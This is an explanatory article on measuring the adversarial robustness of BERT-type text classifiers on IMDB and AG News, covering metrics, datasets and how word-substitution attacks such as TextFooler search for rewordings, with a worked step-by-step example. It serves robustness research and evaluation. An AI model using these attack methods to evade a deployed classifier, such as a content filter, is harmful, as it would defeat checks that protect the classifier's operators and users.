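# Measuring the adversarial robustness of text classifiers on IMDB and AG News: datasets, attack success and query counts

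## What a robustness test of a text classifier measures

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed list. Researchers often test classifiers on IMDB, a collection of film reviews labeled positive or negative, and AG News, a collection of short news items labeled by topic (world, sports, business, or science and technology). Adversarial robustness is how well a classifier keeps giving the right label when someone deliberately rewords the text to make it fail. Researchers measure it with an attack, a program that rewords test texts to try to make the classifier err. They report how often the attack succeeds and how many times it queries the classifier.

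*TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), which introduced a toolkit for running adversarial attacks, gives a short example. A classifier labelled the sentence "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% confidence. After an attack replaced "Perfect" with "Spotless", the classifier labelled the sentence negative with 100% confidence, although the praise is the same to a human reader. The reworded sentence is an adversarial example, a text altered so that the classifier's answer changes but the correct label for a human reader is meant to stay the same. Researchers call the classifier under attack the victim model, and an attack that swaps words for near-synonyms a word-substitution attack. The victim here was a version of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018 and that researchers turn into a classifier by training it further on labelled texts. BERT's usual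 version has about 110 million parameters, which is small by 2026 standards.

The attack that produced "Spotless" is TextFooler, which Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, introduced along with a formal condition for success. For a classifier F and an original text X, an altered text X′ is a valid adversarial example if

F(X′) ≠ F(X) and Sim(X′, X) ≥ ε

Sim is a function that scores the similarity of two texts between 0 and 1, and ε is the lowest score at which the alteration still counts. In practice, an encoder turns each text into a vector, and Sim is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. *Searching for an Effective Defender* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2021) requires the new prediction to differ from the correct label y rather than from the old prediction. The two versions agree whenever the victim classified the original text correctly. When it didn't,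 an attack could "succeed" under Jin and colleagues' version by correcting the classifier's mistake, and under Li and colleagues' version the unaltered text already counts as adversarial. Attacking only the texts that the victim first classified correctly avoids both problems.

The formula uses a similarity score as an imperfect substitute for a human reader. Jin and colleagues asked people to label a shuffled mix of original and altered one-sentence film reviews, including 100 altered ones. The labels for the two versions agreed in 92% of cases. Some of the disagreements may be noise in the human labelling, but in others the rewording probably did change the review's verdict, and the classifier was right to change its answer.

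### What the attacker may see

How hard it is to find an adversarial example depends on what the attacker knows about the victim. Zang, Hou and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Attack*, sorted attacks into four groups on this basis:

- Gradient-based (white-box) attacks require the whole model. The attacker computes how the output would shift with each small change in the input, and so finds the influential words directly.
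- Score-based attacks require only the model's class probabilities for any text the attacker submits.
- Decision-based attacks, also called hard-label or label-only attacks, work from the predicted class alone.
- Blind attacks use no information about the model and mostly perform poorly.

*Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (2020) adds transfer-based attacks, in which the attacker knows something about the victim model's training data and trains a substitute to imitate that model.

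A query is one submission of a text to the victim classifier, which returns its output to the attacker. The attacker learns far more from a query that returns probabilities than from one that returns only a label. Suppose deleting one word from a positive review lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.99 to 0.70, while deleting another word lowers it only to 0.98. The attacker now knows to work on the first word. An attacker who saw only labels would have received "positive" both times and learned almost nothing.

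Most tests on IMDB and AG News are score-based, partly because researchers run the victim on their own machines and an ordinary classifier returns a score for every class. Ready-made attacks also tend to be score-based. In 2020, Zang and colleagues counted many score-based attacks but only a few decision-based ones, none of which worked at the word level. Morris and colleagues' toolkit, TextAttack, offered sixteen attacks, and their overview lists a gradient-based word swap for only one. Wang and Lin (2025) observed in *Tougher Text, Smarter Models* that TextAttack still had only attacks from before 2021 and that OpenAttack, a similar library, had none from after 2020. They used TextAttack's versions because neither library had newer ones.

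More label-only attacks have appeared since then. Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026) justify this work in *LBA* on the grounds that most commercial interfaces return no confidence scores, that queries cost money, and that sending many nearly identical texts may expose the attacker. A score-based test therefore gives the attacker more than an outsider would usually have against a deployed service. It is still not a worst case, because the attacker cannot see the gradients.

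### From a trained model to a row in a table

A robustness test needs a trained classifier to attack, called the victim. Researchers either train one on the dataset's training set, which for IMDB contains 25,000 labelled reviews, or use one that is already trained. *RTD-Guard* (2026) uses the BERT classifiers that come with TextAttack, so other groups can attack exactly the same models. Researchers then measure the victim's clean accuracy, which is the share of unaltered test texts that it classifies correctly.

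Researchers next choose the texts to attack. Jin and colleagues took 1,000 at random from the test set, as did Li and colleagues, and that number has become customary, mostly to save computing time. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) reports that one slow attack on 1,000 IMDB reviews took over three hours, against a model much smaller than BERT. Some researchers draw only from texts that the model already classifies correctly, which affects the arithmetic later on. *S-GBT* (2026) does this, so every model it attacks starts at 100% accuracy. *Effective and Imperceptible Adversarial Textual Attack via Multi-objectivization* (2021) described such sampling as usual and warned that it may bias the result. Wang and Lin prefer to attack the entire test set and did so, though on datasets with one or two thousand test items instead of IMDB's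 25,000.

The attack then works through the sample one text at a time. An attack budget limits the queries it may make, the share of words it may change, and the replacements it may try for each word, and sets how similar the altered text must remain to the original. TextFooler, for example, ranks the words of a text by their influence on the prediction and replaces them in that order until the prediction flips or it runs out of words or budget. If the victim misclassified the original text, the attack skips it and the text counts as an error. For every attacked text, the researchers record whether the attack succeeded and how many queries it used, and usually the share of words changed and the final similarity. They report averages over the sample in the results table.

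Li and colleagues' benchmark contains the following row for BERT without any defence, on IMDB, under TextFooler:

| Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Attack success rate | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92.1% | 10.3% | 88.8% | 488.2 |

The clean accuracy comes from the whole test set. The other three figures come from 1,000 randomly chosen reviews.

Accuracy under attack is the share of all tested texts that the model still classifies correctly after the attack. Here, it classified 103 of 1,000 reviews correctly. With a sample of that size, the margin of error is about two percentage points either way at the 95% level, so a difference of about one point between two models could easily be due to chance.

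The attack success rate is the share of attacked texts that the classifier got right before the attack and wrong after it. The 88.8% rate matches the drop in accuracy from 92.1% to 10.3%, divided by the original 92.1%. The last column is the average number of queries per attacked text. IMDB reviews in this benchmark average 208 words, so TextFooler needed a little more than two queries per word. Li and colleagues treat a higher query count as a sign of a more robust model, because the attacker has to work harder.

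The 10.3% accuracy under attack depends on the combination of BERT, TextFooler and a particular query budget. Jin and colleagues had reported 13.6% for the same kind of model under the same attack on the same dataset, with an average of 1,134 queries, more than twice as many as for the 10.3% result. *SAFER* (2020) gives 20.1% for its undefended BERT under Jin and colleagues' method. Clean accuracy in all three cases was between 90.9% and 92.1%. Sampling error and differences in training can explain some of the spread, but are unlikely to explain ten points. A defence that raised accuracy under attack from 10% to 20% would look like progress, but two measurements of BERT with no defence differ by that much.

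### Why a failed attack proves little

The quantity of interest is the model's robust accuracy, the share of test texts that it labels correctly under every permitted rewording. Nobody can measure this directly because there are too many rewordings to test. Jia and colleagues allowed at most eight near-synonyms for each word, yet the median IMDB review still had 10³¹ permitted versions, and the largest number for a single review was 10²⁷¹. An attack that makes a few hundred or a few thousand queries tests only a tiny fraction of these versions, although its search is directed towards those likely to change the model's label.

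A single successful rewording shows that the model is not robust on that text. If the attack fails, the model may still not be robust there, because a better search might have found an error that this one missed. Accuracy under attack counts every text on which the attack failed as correct, so it is an upper bound on robust accuracy.

A lower bound requires a proof. Certified accuracy is the share of texts for which a proof shows that no permitted change alters a correct prediction. Jia and colleagues obtained theirs by interval bound propagation. The method represents each word as a vector of numbers and draws the smallest box that contains the vectors of the word and all its permitted substitutes. It then calculates, layer by layer, the range of values that the network could produce from anything inside those boxes. If the correct label wins across the entire final range, no combination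 of substitutions can change the answer. The boxes also contain points that correspond to no actual word, and the ranges can widen at every layer, so the method may fail to certify a text on which the model is in fact robust. Robust accuracy lies between the two measurable figures:

certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

Jia and colleagues reported both lower and upper bounds on accuracy under attack for a small convolutional network, an older and simpler design than BERT, on 1,000 IMDB reviews. Their attack was a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of altered texts and repeatedly mutates and recombines them.

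| How they trained the network | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.1% | 7.9% |
| With randomly reworded copies added | 0.3% | 35.2% |
| To minimise the worst case inside the boxes | 74.2% | 75.0% |

For the network trained on the worst case, the two figures place robust accuracy within a one-point range, but this training lowered clean accuracy from 89% to 81%. The network trained with reworded copies has more than four times the standard network's accuracy under attack, but its true robust accuracy could be anywhere from 0.3% to 35.2%. A stronger attack might lower the upper figure, or a tighter proof might raise the lower one. Jia and colleagues did not determine which.

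Tables for BERT seldom give a lower bound on accuracy under attack. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports no usable result from interval bounds on BERT, because the intervals grow exponentially with the depth of the network. Other methods of proof do work on BERT. *SAFER* runs the classifier on many randomly reworded copies of a text and derives a guarantee from the statistics of the outputs. It certifies 87.35% on IMDB, so accuracy cannot fall below that level under any attack that uses only the synonyms covered by the proof. Li and colleagues nevertheless measured 39.5% for the same defence under TextFooler. They gave the attacker a different set of synonyms from the defender's, and the proof does not cover words outside the defender's set. They also averaged the outputs for the copies instead of taking a vote, which makes the attack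 easier. Both the lower bound from a proof and the upper bound from an attack hold only for a stated set of permitted changes.

The upper bound has a similar limitation. If a rewording passes the similarity threshold but turns a favourable review into a hostile one, the attack counts as a success even though the classifier made no mistake. Accuracy under attack may then be too low by a human standard.

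An attack can also fail because something about the model obstructs its search. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) describes how some models yield inaccurate gradients, which misdirect gradient-based attacks and inflate the measured accuracy under attack.

*Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* notes that testing of this kind "only yields an upper bound of robustness". Researchers can at least check whether an attack was strong enough to be worth running. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes running the same attack on a deliberately vulnerable variant of the defended model. If the attack fails on this variant, its failure against the real defence is poor evidence of robustness. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends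 increasing the attack budget step by step and confirming that the success rate rises with it. It also recommends adaptive attacks, which the attacker redesigns with knowledge of the defence.

### From separate attack papers to a common protocol

In the late 2010s each new attack came with its own code, sample of texts and victim models, and Morris and colleagues complained that published descriptions often left out details needed to repeat the work. Their 2020 toolkit rebuilt sixteen attacks from interchangeable parts so that researchers could run them on the same models. Papers on defences still differed in where the attacker's synonyms came from, how many queries it could make and how much of a text it could change. To remove these differences, Li and colleagues set common limits on all three in 2021 and tested eleven existing and new defences under them on IMDB and AG News. This only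 partly standardised later work. Wang and Lin, who knew of no later benchmark like it in January 2025, kept its metrics but judged two datasets too narrow and chose six others. Newer papers have kept the old datasets but have not settled on one attack. *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* (2025) tests its own search methods on IMDB and AG News. *RTD-Guard* also uses both datasets, and *S-GBT* runs three attacks on IMDB, none of them TextFooler.

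## The two datasets: long film reviews and short news items

Both datasets were created for purposes other than testing robustness. Maas, Daly and colleagues (2011), in *Learning Word Vectors for Sentiment Analysis*, collected the film reviews to test a method for representing words as vectors. Existing methods placed words that occur in similar contexts near each other. This put "wonderful" close to "amazing", but didn't capture that both words are strongly positive and opposite in sentiment to "terrible". Maas and colleagues wanted vectors that also captured sentiment, so they needed many texts whose sentiment was already known. They used reviews from the Internet Movie Database, a website where users review films and rate them from one to ten stars.

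### Where the texts and labels came from

Maas and colleagues labelled IMDB reviews with four stars or fewer as negative and those with seven or more as positive, and left reviews with five or six stars out of the labelled set. Half of the 50,000 labelled reviews are positive, and the set is divided evenly into training and test sets. The release also contains 50,000 unlabelled reviews, including neutral ones, for methods that learn from raw text.

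Maas and colleagues also wanted to avoid a flaw they had found in an older collection of 2,000 film reviews. In that collection, 1,299 reviews shared their film with at least one other review, and reviews of the same film often had the same label. In the usual random splits, about half of the test reviews matched a training review in both film and label. A classifier could score well by learning to associate a certain character's name with praise. For IMDB, Maas and colleagues therefore took at most 30 reviews of any film and used different films for training and testing.

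According to *Large Movie Review Dataset v1.0*, the notes that accompany the data, each file name contains the review's star rating, so "200_8.txt" is review number 200, with eight stars. Researchers could use the ratings to check whether attacks succeed more often on lukewarm seven-star reviews than on ten-star ones.

Zhang, Zhao and LeCun (2015) created AG News for *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification*, in which they wanted to show that a neural network could classify text by reading single characters, with no built-in knowledge of words. They built eight large datasets because such networks need a lot of training data, and AG News was the smallest. They started with a public collection of 496,835 categorised articles from more than 2,000 news outlets and kept only the titles and descriptions of articles in the four largest categories. Each AG News text is therefore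 a headline joined to a short summary.

*Text Understanding from Scratch* (2015), an early version of the same work, gives the size of the four categories before sampling: 81,456 articles for World, 62,163 for Sports, 56,656 for Business and 41,194 for Sci/Tech. The researchers balanced the dataset by drawing 30,000 articles at random from each category for training and 1,900 for testing, for totals of 120,000 and 7,600. Because the draw was random, two outlets' reports of the same event can end up in different sets, one in training and the other in testing, whereas the IMDB training and test sets have no films in common.

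Simple methods did well on both datasets. On IMDB, a classifier that only counted words reached 88.2% accuracy, and the best system of Maas and colleagues reached 88.9%. On AG News, the most accurate model that Zhang and colleagues tried counted words and short word sequences. It reached 92.36%, higher than any of their own character-level networks. BERT later reached about 92% on IMDB and between 94% and 95% on AG News. Most of the labels can therefore be guessed from the words and phrases in a text, which are what a word-substitution attack changes.

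### Why researchers test on both

Both datasets are free to download and balanced, so accuracy is easy to interpret. A classifier that always gave the same answer would score 50% on IMDB and 25% on AG News. Clean accuracy is high, which leaves nearly the whole sample open to attack. Jin and colleagues measured BERT's accuracy at 92.2% on the full IMDB test set and 94.6% on the full AG News test set, but only 85.8% on MR, a set of one-sentence film reviews. IMDB has long texts with sentiment labels and AG News has short texts with topic labels, so a defence that works on both is less likely to depend on one kind of text.

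After the first few papers, comparability became another reason to use IMDB and AG News, since researchers with a new defence needed earlier scores to compare it with. Meng and Wattenhofer (2020), in *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, ran their attack on these two datasets. Li, Song and Qiu (2022), in *Text Adversarial Purification as Defense against Adversarial Attacks*, tested their defence on the same pair. Colombo, Picot and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Stronger Textual Attack Detectors*, added SST-2, which contains short film-review texts. In March 2026, *RTD-Guard* combined the pair with restaurant reviews from Yelp. The 2025 benchmark by Wang and Lin is an exception, as it uses neither dataset.

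### How long the texts are

The published figures for average length do not quite agree, especially for IMDB.

| Source | IMDB, words | AG News, words | Kind of average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues (2021) | 208 | 44 | Mean |
| Jin and colleagues | 215 | 43 | Mean |
| Li, Song and Qiu | 220 | 40 | Mean |
| Meng and Wattenhofer | 258 | 43 | Mean, IMDB reviews cut at 600 words |
| *RTD-Guard* | 161 | 44 | Median |

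The reported averages differ partly because researchers count words differently. Meng and Wattenhofer split their texts with NLTK, a software library that treats punctuation marks as separate items and breaks "don't" in two. This raises the count, and their mean of 258 for IMDB would be higher if they had not cut the longest reviews. The counting method can't fully explain the differences, because they got an ordinary mean of 43 for AG News with the same software. Researchers may also have measured different samples.

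The median is lower than the means because a minority of very long reviews pulls the mean up. An IMDB review is about five times as long as an AG News item by the means, but less than four times as long by the medians, which better describe a typical pair. AG News also has outliers, and the longest item in Meng and Wattenhofer's count has 248 words, nearly as many as their average film review.

### What length gives the attacker

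A longer text gives the attacker more places to make a change. Suppose an attacker may change at most m words in a text of L words, and has K candidate replacements for each. The number of different altered texts is

N = Σ C(L, j) · Kʲ, summed over j = 1 to m

where C(L, j) is the number of ways to choose j positions out of L. Nearly all of the total comes from the last term, in which the attacker uses every permitted change.

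Li and colleagues allowed the attacker 50 candidate replacements per word. The attacker could change up to 30% of the words in an AG News item but only 10% in an IMDB review, partly because the reviews are much longer.

| | AG News | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Words in the text | 44 | 208 |
| Words the attacker may change | 13 | 20 |
| Ways to choose the positions | 5 × 10¹⁰ | 4 × 10²⁷ |
| Ways to fill them | 1 × 10²² | 1 × 10³⁴ |
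| Altered texts | 6 × 10³² | 4 × 10⁶¹ |

Rounding 10 per cent of 208 words (20.8) up to 21 would raise the IMDB total to about 2 × 10⁶⁴. A review of median length, with 161 words and 16 permitted changes, has about 7 × 10⁴⁸ altered versions. All these totals are overestimates, because the similarity threshold rules out many combinations and some words have fewer than 50 usable candidates.

Although IMDB reviews are longer than AG News items, the caps allow the attacker only seven more changes on IMDB. Those seven changes multiply the total by about 10¹², and the wider choice of positions multiplies it by about 10¹⁷. An attacker on IMDB therefore gains more from having more positions to choose from than from being allowed more changes.

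Any attack tries only a tiny fraction of these combinations, so we can't tell from the totals how often it will succeed. The 2019 results of TextFooler against BERT are more useful for judging success rates. Jin and colleagues allowed up to 50 synonyms per word and set no cap on the share of words changed. The table adds MR and Yelp, which have sentiment labels like IMDB but different text lengths. The number of words changed is approximate because it is the average share changed multiplied by the average length.

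| Dataset | Average words | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Share of words changed | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 20 | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 3 | 166 |
| AG News | 43 | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 9 | 357 |
| Yelp | 152 | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% | 21 | 827 |
| IMDB | 215 | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 13 | 1,134 |

TextFooler did about equally well on IMDB and AG News. It reduced accuracy to 13.6% on IMDB and 12.5% on AG News, and with 1,000 texts each, the difference could be chance. Both figures are far below random guessing because the attack searches each text separately for changes that make the classifier answer wrongly.

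The share of words changed cannot be used to compare how much work an attack had to do on the two datasets, because reviews are much longer than news items. The attack changed 22.0% of the words on AG News and 6.1% on IMDB, which is about nine words in a news item and thirteen in a review. The effect of length is clearer with Meng and Wattenhofer's attack, which had full access to two older kinds of network. It replaced 15% to 16% of the words on AG News and about 3% on IMDB, or roughly seven words per news item and eight per review, based on average lengths.

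Comparing MR with IMDB comes closest to isolating the effect of length, because both consist of film reviews labelled positive or negative. IMDB texts are over ten times as long, but TextFooler changed only about four times as many words in them. Length is not the only influence, since TextFooler had to change more words in Yelp reviews than in IMDB reviews, even though Yelp reviews are shorter.

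The share of words changed also affects the similarity score. The altered texts had an average similarity to the originals of 0.86 on IMDB and 0.57 on AG News. Jin and colleagues found that the share of words changed accounted for 94% of the variation in similarity across their five classification datasets. Nine replacements in a 43-word news item change far more of its content than thirteen in a 215-word review. A fixed similarity threshold is therefore likely to block more attacks on AG News.

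Queries grow with text length, but not quite in proportion. TextFooler used about eight queries per word on the shorter texts of MR and AG News, and a little over five on the longer texts of Yelp and IMDB. *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* (2023) found a similar effect with quite different texts. Its long-text tasks took several hundred to several thousand queries per attacked example, while good attacks on its short-text tasks needed roughly 60 to 100.

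### Harder to defend or harder to attack

Li and colleagues describe IMDB as harder to defend than AG News, and suggest that longer texts give the attacker a larger space to search. Colombo and colleagues describe IMDB as harder to attack than SST-2 because attacks on it took more queries on average, a reason that would also apply to a comparison with AG News. They ran nine attacks against BERT and RoBERTa, a later model of similar design. Success rates differed little between the two models but varied by more than 20 percentage points depending on the dataset.

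The two claims are compatible because they refer to different quantities. Li and colleagues measured the share of texts the model still classified correctly after an attack. Under TextFooler, BERT with no defence scored 10.3% on IMDB and 19.1% on AG News, and the gap was wider under the other two attacks. Nine of the eleven defences also did worse on IMDB under TextFooler. Colombo and colleagues measured how many queries the attack needed. An attacker with queries to spare will usually succeed more often on IMDB, but each success there takes more queries and so costs more if the attacker pays per query.

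Much of the difference in query counts comes from the length of the texts rather than the model's resistance. TextFooler first deletes each word in turn to see which ones matter, which takes one query per word. In Li and colleagues' results, it used 488 queries per text on IMDB and 317 on AG News. Subtracting one query per word leaves about 280 and 273, so the search for replacements took nearly the same number of queries on both datasets. In the 2019 figures, the same subtraction leaves about 919 queries for IMDB and 314 for AG News, so the search for replacements also took more queries on the longer reviews.

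The claim that IMDB is harder to defend depends partly on the caps on how many words an attack can change. In 2019, when TextFooler had no cap, BERT ended with nearly the same accuracy on both datasets. Successful attacks on AG News changed an average of 22.0% of the words, so some must have come close to 30% or exceeded it, and a 30% cap would have stopped the ones above it. On IMDB, the average was 6.1%, well below the later cap of 10%. The caps may therefore have protected the AG News classifier more. They can't explain everything, because Li and colleagues measured a lower accuracy on IMDB than Jin and colleagues had, despite giving the attack less freedom.

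### What changes when the label is a topic

An IMDB label records an opinion, which reviewers express largely through evaluative words such as "great" and "tedious". An attacker can replace these words with any of their many near-synonyms. In one of Meng and Wattenhofer's examples, the attack replaced "tedious" with "wordy" in a negative review. The network's confidence in the correct label fell from 99% to 40%, so it classified the review as positive. The reviewer had also called the film very ordinary and was glad to have missed it at the cinema, but the network gave these remarks too little weight.

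The evidence for a topic tends to be more widely spread. A report on a football match may name two clubs, a stadium, a player and a score, and any two of these would identify it as sport. Jin and colleagues' results fit this. AG News items are about twice as long as MR sentences, but TextFooler had to change about three times as many words in them. When the researchers replaced randomly chosen words instead of the most influential ones, accuracy on AG News fell only from 94.2% to 80.8%, although the attack changed 22.0% of the words. On MR, accuracy fell from 86.0% to 68.3% with 16.7% of the words changed.

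The number of classes may also affect robustness. With two classes, the prediction changes as soon as the probability of the correct one drops below 0.5, but with four, the correct class can still have the highest probability at just above 0.25 if the other three share the rest about equally. The attacker therefore has to shift probability towards one wrong topic in particular, though there are three to choose from.

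Some AG News items are still fragile. Meng and Wattenhofer give the example of an item headlined "Osaka school killer of 8, Yakuza boss executed". When their attack replaced "killer" with "slayer", an LSTM's probability for World dropped from 98.2% to 1.6%, and it classified the item as Sports. The LSTM, an older design than BERT, evidently relied on one word despite the names and subject matter around it.

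Names cause more trouble in news items than in film reviews. Ordinary adjectives usually have near-synonyms, but names do not, and the words closest to "Osaka" in a collection of word vectors may well be other Japanese cities. If an attack changes "Osaka" to "Kyoto", the correct topic is still World, so the altered text satisfies the usual definition of an adversarial example even though it now reports an event that did not happen. In a film review, changing the city where a scene takes place would rarely affect the verdict.

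A swap can also change the topic. Suppose an attack replaced "Arsenal" with "armoury" in a headline about the football club. If the classifier then answered World, that label would be reasonable for the new text, but the test would record a success for the attacker. Swapping common nouns can also produce strange text. *RTD-Guard* quotes an attack that turned "fraud squad chief" into "hoax battalion leiter". Jin and colleagues' check with human readers used MR sentences, so it gives no direct evidence about news.

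The idea that replacing words with synonyms preserves a text's topic is as old as the dataset. Zhang and colleagues enlarged their training data by replacing randomly chosen words with synonyms from a thesaurus, favouring those closest in meaning. This reduced errors for some networks on AG News and increased them for others. The researchers wanted to improve ordinary accuracy and did not test whether the replacements also protected the networks from an attacker.

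### Doubtful labels, cut texts and other weaknesses

Neither dataset was labelled by people who read each text to classify it. On IMDB, a reviewer may give eight stars and then spend most of the review on complaints. Leaving out five- and six-star reviews removes the most doubtful cases, but not these mismatches between rating and text. On AG News, the categories overlap. One of Meng and Wattenhofer's examples, labelled Sci/Tech, reports that a court sentenced a sender of junk e-mail to nine years in prison. After their attack replaced "slammer" with "jailhouse", the network classified the item as Business. A person might also hesitate over it, and could reasonably have chosen World.

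A wrong label can affect a robustness test in two ways. If the classifier gives the correct answer, the test counts it as an error and the attack skips the text. If the classifier gives the same wrong answer as the label, an attack that changes it to the correct answer counts as a success. If 2% of labels were wrong, a sample of 1,000 texts would contain 20 mislabelled ones, and correcting them could change accuracy under attack by at most two points. That matters when comparing two defences a point apart, but hardly at all when a defence gains thirty points.

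Label errors should also keep clean accuracy somewhat below 100%, but *RTD-Guard* reports 99.0% for its BERT classifier on IMDB. Colombo and colleagues, who also used models available through TextAttack, report 91.9% for BERT, and the other papers discussed here report between about 91% and 94%. The gap is far too large to be due to chance on a test set of 25,000 reviews. The 99.0% may have been measured on different texts, perhaps even on reviews the model had trained on.

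Long reviews are also difficult because the classifier may process only part of them. BERT accepts at most 512 tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and researchers often set a lower limit, such as 128 or 256, to save memory and time. Any text after the limit is cut off. Film reviewers often save their verdict for the end, so the cut may remove the clearest statement of opinion. AG News items rarely reach even the lower limits.

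Cutting the text also distorts the measurements. If a model reads only the first 128 tokens of a 400-word review, an attack that tests every word uses more than 270 queries on words that cannot affect the prediction, which inflates the query count. If the attacker may change 10% of the review, all 40 changes can go into the part that the model reads, where they amount to nearly a third of the words. The reported modification rate would still be no more than 10%. Replacements can also shift the cutoff, because BERT splits rare words into several tokens, and a rare synonym near the beginning may push later words past the limit. Two IMDB scores are therefore hard to compare unless the attacked models had the same sequence length.

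Both datasets have been public for over a decade, so recent language models may have been exposed to the test texts, and possibly the labels, during pretraining, the initial training on a large body of general text. This is less of a concern for BERT, which was pretrained on books and the English Wikipedia. But Wikipedia articles on films often summarise what critics thought, so a pretrained model may already associate a title with praise or scorn. Maas and colleagues put different films in the training and test sets to prevent that kind of shortcut, but this does not affect what a model learned in pretraining. Familiarity with the test texts would raise clean accuracy, and it might raise accuracy under attack if the model could still recognise a review after a few changes.

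Both datasets are in English, and so are the synonym lists and word vectors that the attacks use. In 2015, Zhang and colleagues had to leave another of their datasets, which consisted of Chinese news, out of their synonym experiments because they had no Chinese thesaurus. In languages where adjectives and verbs agree with nouns, replacing a single word can also break the grammar, so an attack would have to change several words together or search among fewer candidates. Scores on IMDB and AG News reveal little about how well a classifier would resist attacks in those languages.

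## How the standard attacks search for a changed prediction

An attack has to choose which of the permitted rewordings to submit to the classifier. In TextAttack, Morris and colleagues divide every attack into four parts:

- The goal function decides whether the attack has succeeded. On IMDB and AG News the goal is usually untargeted, so any wrong label will do. A targeted attack has to produce one particular wrong label.
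- The transformation generates altered texts, for example by replacing a word with a synonym or swapping two letters.
- The constraints reject altered texts that break a rule, such as a minimum similarity to the original.
- The search method decides which words to work on, in what order, and which alterations to keep.

The transformation and the constraints together fix the search space, which is the set of texts that the attack could in principle submit. In *Searching for a Search Method* (2020), Yoo, Morris and colleagues write this set as

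S(x) = { T(x) : C₁, …, Cₘ all hold for x and T(x) }

where T(x) is an altered version of the text x and each C is a constraint. A score-based attack compares the members of this set by 1 − F_y(x′), where F_y(x′) is the probability that the victim gives to the correct label y for the altered text x′. The higher this score, the closer the classifier is to an error.

### TextFooler, step by step

TextFooler ranks words by what happens to the prediction when it deletes them. Jin and colleagues define the importance I of a word w in a text X with correct label Y as

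I(w) = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X∖w)

where X∖w is the text without w. If the deletion alone changes the prediction to another label Z, the attack adds the rise in that label's probability:

I(w) = [F_Y(X) − F_Y(X∖w)] + [F_Z(X∖w) − F_Z(X)]

The attack sorts the words by importance and drops stop words such as "the" and "when", because replacing them tends to wreck the grammar.

For the most important remaining word, TextFooler then looks up as many as 50 neighbours in a set of word vectors. Ordinary word vectors are a poor source of synonyms. Roth, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing*, point out that they place "fast" near "slow" and "east" near "west". TextFooler instead uses counter-fitted vectors, which researchers have adjusted after training to pull synonyms together and push antonyms and merely related words apart. Each word still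 has only one vector for all its senses, so the neighbours of "club" may include words for a heavy stick.

A part-of-speech tagger removes candidates that are a different part of speech from the original word, and a sentence encoder removes those that make the whole text too dissimilar. In Jin and colleagues' prose, the encoder compares the candidate text with the original, but in their pseudocode it compares the candidate text with the version the attack has altered so far. Under the pseudocode, each step could pass the check while the text drifted far from the original.

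TextFooler queries the victim model on every remaining candidate. If any of them change the prediction, it picks the one most similar to the original text and stops. Otherwise, it keeps the swap that most lowers confidence in the correct label, if any does, and moves on to the next word.

Suppose a classifier reads the invented headline "Striker rejects record offer from rival club" and gives Sports a probability of 0.90 and Business 0.07. All the numbers in this example are made up. TextFooler deletes each word once:

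| Deleted word | Probability of Sports | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| striker | 0.42 (Business rises to 0.50) | 0.91 |
| club | 0.61 | 0.29 |
| rival | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| record | 0.84 | 0.06 |
| rejects | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| from | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| offer | 0.93 | −0.03 |

Deleting "striker" changes the prediction, so the word's importance is (0.90 − 0.42) + (0.50 − 0.07) = 0.91. The word's neighbours include "forward", "assailant", "attacker" and "scorer". The tagger mislabels "forward" as an adverb and removes it, although it is the best synonym of the four. The sentence encoder removes "assailant". Substituting "attacker" lowers the probability of Sports to 0.58, while "scorer" lowers it only to 0.88, so the attack keeps "attacker".

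The next word is "club". The encoder removes "bat", which leaves three candidates. "Team" raises the Sports score slightly, to 0.60. "Organisation" lowers it to 0.31 and makes World the most likely topic. "Association" lowers it to 0.37, below Business at 0.41. The last two both change the prediction, and TextFooler chooses "association" because it keeps the text more similar to the original, even though "organisation" lowers the Sports score further. The result is "Attacker rejects record offer from rival association", which the classifier labels Business. The attack used 13 queries: one for the original headline, seven for the deletions and five for the candidates.

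TextFooler's search takes some shortcuts. It ranks the words once, on the original text, and does not rank them again after a swap, although "offer" may matter more once "striker" has been replaced. It never returns to a word it has already replaced. Deleting a word also measures how much the classifier relies on that word, not how much its synonyms can change the output.

Yoo and colleagues measured how much ranking helps by comparing it with replacing words in random order. In attacks on BERT using Yelp reviews, the benefit depended on the source of synonyms. Ranking words by the effect of deleting each one raised the success rate from 72.3% to 91.9% with one source, from 29.9% to 33.7% with another, and from 53.9% to 54.3% with a third. The ranked attacks also changed fewer words but used more queries.

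### How the other standard attacks differ

Four other attacks appear again and again in robustness tests. Morris and colleagues describe all of them with the same goal and the same greedy search through a ranking of words. The main differences lie in the replacements and the constraints, as their toolkit lists them:

| Attack | Source of alterations | Main constraints |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler (2019) | Counter-fitted word vectors | Word similarity, part of speech, sentence similarity |
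| TextBugger (2018) | Inserted, deleted, swapped or replaced letters | Sentence similarity |
| BERT-Attack (2020) | BERT's predictions for the position | Sentence similarity, maximum number of changed words |
| PWWS (2019) | Synonyms from WordNet, a lexical database | None beyond leaving stop words alone |
| DeepWordBug (2018) | Inserted, deleted, swapped or replaced letters | Maximum number of letter edits |

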